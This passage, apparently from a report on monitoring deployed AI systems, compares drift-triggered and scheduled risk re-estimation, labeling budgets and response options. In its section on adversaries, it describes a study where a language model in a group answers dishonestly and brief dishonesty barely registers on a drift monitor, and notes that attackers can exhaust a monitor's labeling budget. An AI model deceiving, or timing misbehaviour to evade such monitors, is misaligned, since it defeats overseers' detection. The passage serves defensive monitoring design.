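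The analysis of MLDemon assumes a limit on the total variation distance between the data distributions at consecutive steps. Under this limit, MLDemon and labeling at fixed intervals both achieve the best possible worst-case performance, up to constant factors. A policy that requests labels only when the inputs drift has no useful worst-case guarantee, because accuracy can fall without visible input drift. In experiments, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than labeling at fixed intervals.

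*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses input drift to decide when to start intensive labeling, but uses only the labels to decide whether to raise an alarm, because similar drift can accompany either a lower or a higher error rate. In one experiment with census data, a model trained on Californians predicted income in other places. The average inputs in South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

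Cao also proves that monitoring input drift can reduce the time needed to detect a change. A monitor that labels one input in 100 on a fixed schedule may leave the first 99 inputs after a change unlabeled. No schedule based only on earlier labels can remove this kind of delay. In a second task, predicting travel times with labels for about 0.2% of inputs, the drift-triggered monitor detected harmful shifts after about 860 to 1,050 inputs. The fastest of three monitors that used only labels took more than 18 times as long.

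When Cao changed the errors without changing the inputs, the drift-triggered monitor detected none of 500 simulated changes within 200,000 inputs. A monitor that used only labels detected 498, and a combination of the two detected 451. The drift-triggered monitor also responded to harmless drift, requesting more than 99% of all labels for the inputs from Washington, where the model had improved. An operator who uses drift to request labels therefore needs a separate cap on spending and a fixed share of labels requested regardless of drift.

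### Responses in order of cost

**Reweighting** the old results needs no new labels and takes minutes. It works when the operator knows which categories have grown and has tested all of them. Manoharan rejects it for power grids because the control system changes which conditions arise, so nobody knows the ratio of new to old frequencies that reweighting requires. Similarly, users of an assistant may change their requests in response to its answers, in ways the categories do not capture.

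**Labeling a fresh random sample** avoids this problem because the operator doesn't have to model the shift. Suppose security requests make up 15% of traffic and the harm rates are unchanged, so the actual risk is 0.0038. A sample of 6,600 conversations gives about an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.006. The system passes if at most 29 outcomes are harmful. Labeling the sample takes about two weeks at 500 labels a day. If the harm rate for security requests had doubled, the sample would contain about 45 harmful outcomes, and the system would almost certainly fail.

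The labels must come from outside the system under test. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study models that scientists use to predict the results of expensive experiments. They construct a case in which a model that supplies its own evidence certifies the wrong answer every time. They propose that a model should earn a "license" through an audit against real experiments, and that the license should expire when the model or its inputs change. In their tests of outdated licenses, the worst-case bound based on total variation (TV) distance was too loose to be informative at any level of drift. The first breach of the guarantee occurred at a TV distance of about 0.2, and a new audit restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

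**Rerunning the full evaluation** takes 40,000 labels in the running example. It gives new bounds for every category and a new reference distribution, whereas the fresh sample covers only the current mix. A fresh sample of 6,600 with 15% security requests contains about 990 of them, too few for the tight bound on that category that would be needed if its share grew again.

**Restricting use** is usually the most disruptive response, because users lose part of the service. If security requests reached 25% of traffic, the reweighted bound would be 0.0073. If declined requests count as harmless, declining a random quarter of the security requests would bring the bound back below 0.006. This is less certain to work if the system chooses which requests to decline. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models that make decisions and abstain when their risk score is too high. Under shifted data, even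 the best abstention rules exceeded a 10% risk limit in two or three of 27 tests. For a severe harm, the operator should restrict use before measuring, because labeling takes two weeks and the system could cause harm in that time.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests a similar tiered policy on a model that predicts loan defaults. Recalibrating the model's probabilities costs 1 unit, retraining costs 5 and doing both costs 6. The operator does nothing while drift is below a first threshold. Between the first and second thresholds, the operator recalibrates only if the probabilities have become inaccurate. Above the second, the operator retrains, and also recalibrates if performance has fallen.

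### Changes that need a new estimate whatever the drift

After a system is updated, the old labels describe the previous version, even if the inputs are identical. Abbas and colleagues warn that a model update can silently change already validated behavior. If updates arrive every week, a full evaluation each time may be impossible, and *SoK* notes that under continuous delivery there may be no stable version to certify. Richter and colleagues' same-prompt test could screen small updates, with a full evaluation whenever it detects a change. It would still miss changes that affect only rare inputs.

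New kinds of users or tools can produce requests that nobody has tested. Without labels, the upper bound on their harm rate is 1, so in the running example they would use up the whole margin once they made up 0.3% of traffic. If reviewers label 300 of the new requests and find no harm, the upper bound falls to about 1%. The new requests could then grow to more than a third of all traffic, replacing writing help, before the reweighted bound reached the limit, though that bound would hold with 90% confidence instead of 95%. A new tool may also make old requests more dangerous, in which case the operator has to retest them.

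A small but dangerous category of requests needs its own trigger. Suppose requests about dangerous pathogens make up 0.01% of traffic, and their share could triple before reaching the operator's limit for catastrophic harm. Tripling would change the total variation distance (TV) by only 0.0002, which most drift tests would miss. But on a service with a million requests a day, the daily count would rise from about 100 to 300, which is obvious within a day. The operator should count these requests directly and set the trigger on the ratio of their current share to their original share.

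Adversaries can keep their requests within ordinary categories and at ordinary rates while they search for ones that the system handles badly. They can also act briefly. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studies groups of language models that answer questions together, where one member may start to behave dishonestly. The monitor uses total variation distance (TV) to compare each member's pattern of answers in two labeled periods. Chance alone produced a TV of 0.033. When dishonest answers filled a fifth of the second period, TV was 0.074, but when they filled a tenth, it was 0.036, barely above the chance level. By analogy, a monthly comparison could miss an attack that lasts three days, about a tenth of the month.

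Cao's monitor used nearly all its labels on harmless inputs from Washington, so an attacker could also exhaust a similar monitor's labeling budget by flooding it with unusual but harmless requests before the real attack. For these reasons, a newly published attack method or a confirmed incident should prompt new adversarial testing, regardless of the measured drift.

### Re-estimating on a schedule

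If input drift predicts harm poorly and misses changes in conditional risk, an operator could ignore it and re-estimate risk on fixed dates. A schedule needs no threshold, and outsiders can easily check whether the operator kept to it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes scheduled re-estimation for AI agents that need to use words in the same way. At fixed intervals, the agents judge a new set of recent events, and a term loses its certificate if the new upper bound on disagreement exceeds the limit.

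The best evidence for schedules comes from research on retraining. Retraining changes a model instead of measuring its risk, but it raises the same question of how to use a limited budget. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The table shows accuracy on synthetic data after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
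|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when a test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly outperformed the triggered policies under sudden and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the triggered policies did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The error threshold policy used 66–77% of its retraining budget before the drift started, while the statistical test often failed to detect gradual drift at all.

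The threshold failed largely because it was set too low, so its failure is weak evidence against triggers in general. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy retrained whenever the average over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%. That average has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal, which made frequent false alarms inevitable. Both policies also relied on immediate labels, whereas a drift trigger for a safety estimate relies mainly on inputs.

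Dasari also found that a schedule can fail when the work takes longer than the interval between runs. When retraining was planned every 500 steps but took 520, the system skipped every other retraining. An operator who plans a risk evaluation every two months but needs 80 days to label the data would have the same problem.

Other comparisons favor triggers. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a learned policy that used drift and performance signals did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Rahman and Tabassum's selective policy cut the cost of retraining by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. But they chose its thresholds using drift from the same nine years they tested it on, which probably makes the result look better than it should. They also measured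 drift between neighboring years, so they could have missed a slow trend. For malware detection, where attackers adapt, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining only after detected drift was about as accurate as retraining at every interval.

The strongest objection to relying on a schedule alone is that harm can occur between evaluations. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day and its risk per request doubles from 0.00185 just after an evaluation. It would cause about 1,850 extra harmful outcomes a day, or more than 330,000 by the next evaluation six months later. A drift trigger would prompt an earlier estimate only if the inputs had also changed.

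Spreading the labeling over time would shorten the delay. The 40,000 labels for one evaluation amount to about 220 a day over six months. If reviewers labeled that many random conversations each day, they could detect the doubling in a little over three weeks, or somewhat longer with a correction for repeated checks. Random conversations contain few security requests, so the operator would still need an occasional full evaluation to keep the bound for that category tight.

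A sensible rule therefore combines continuous labeling of randomly sampled inputs with a deadline for the next full evaluation. Drift can bring that deadline forward, but a low drift score should never postpone it. Dasari suggests a similar approach to retraining, with regular updates and extra ones when drift appears, but leaves testing it to future work.
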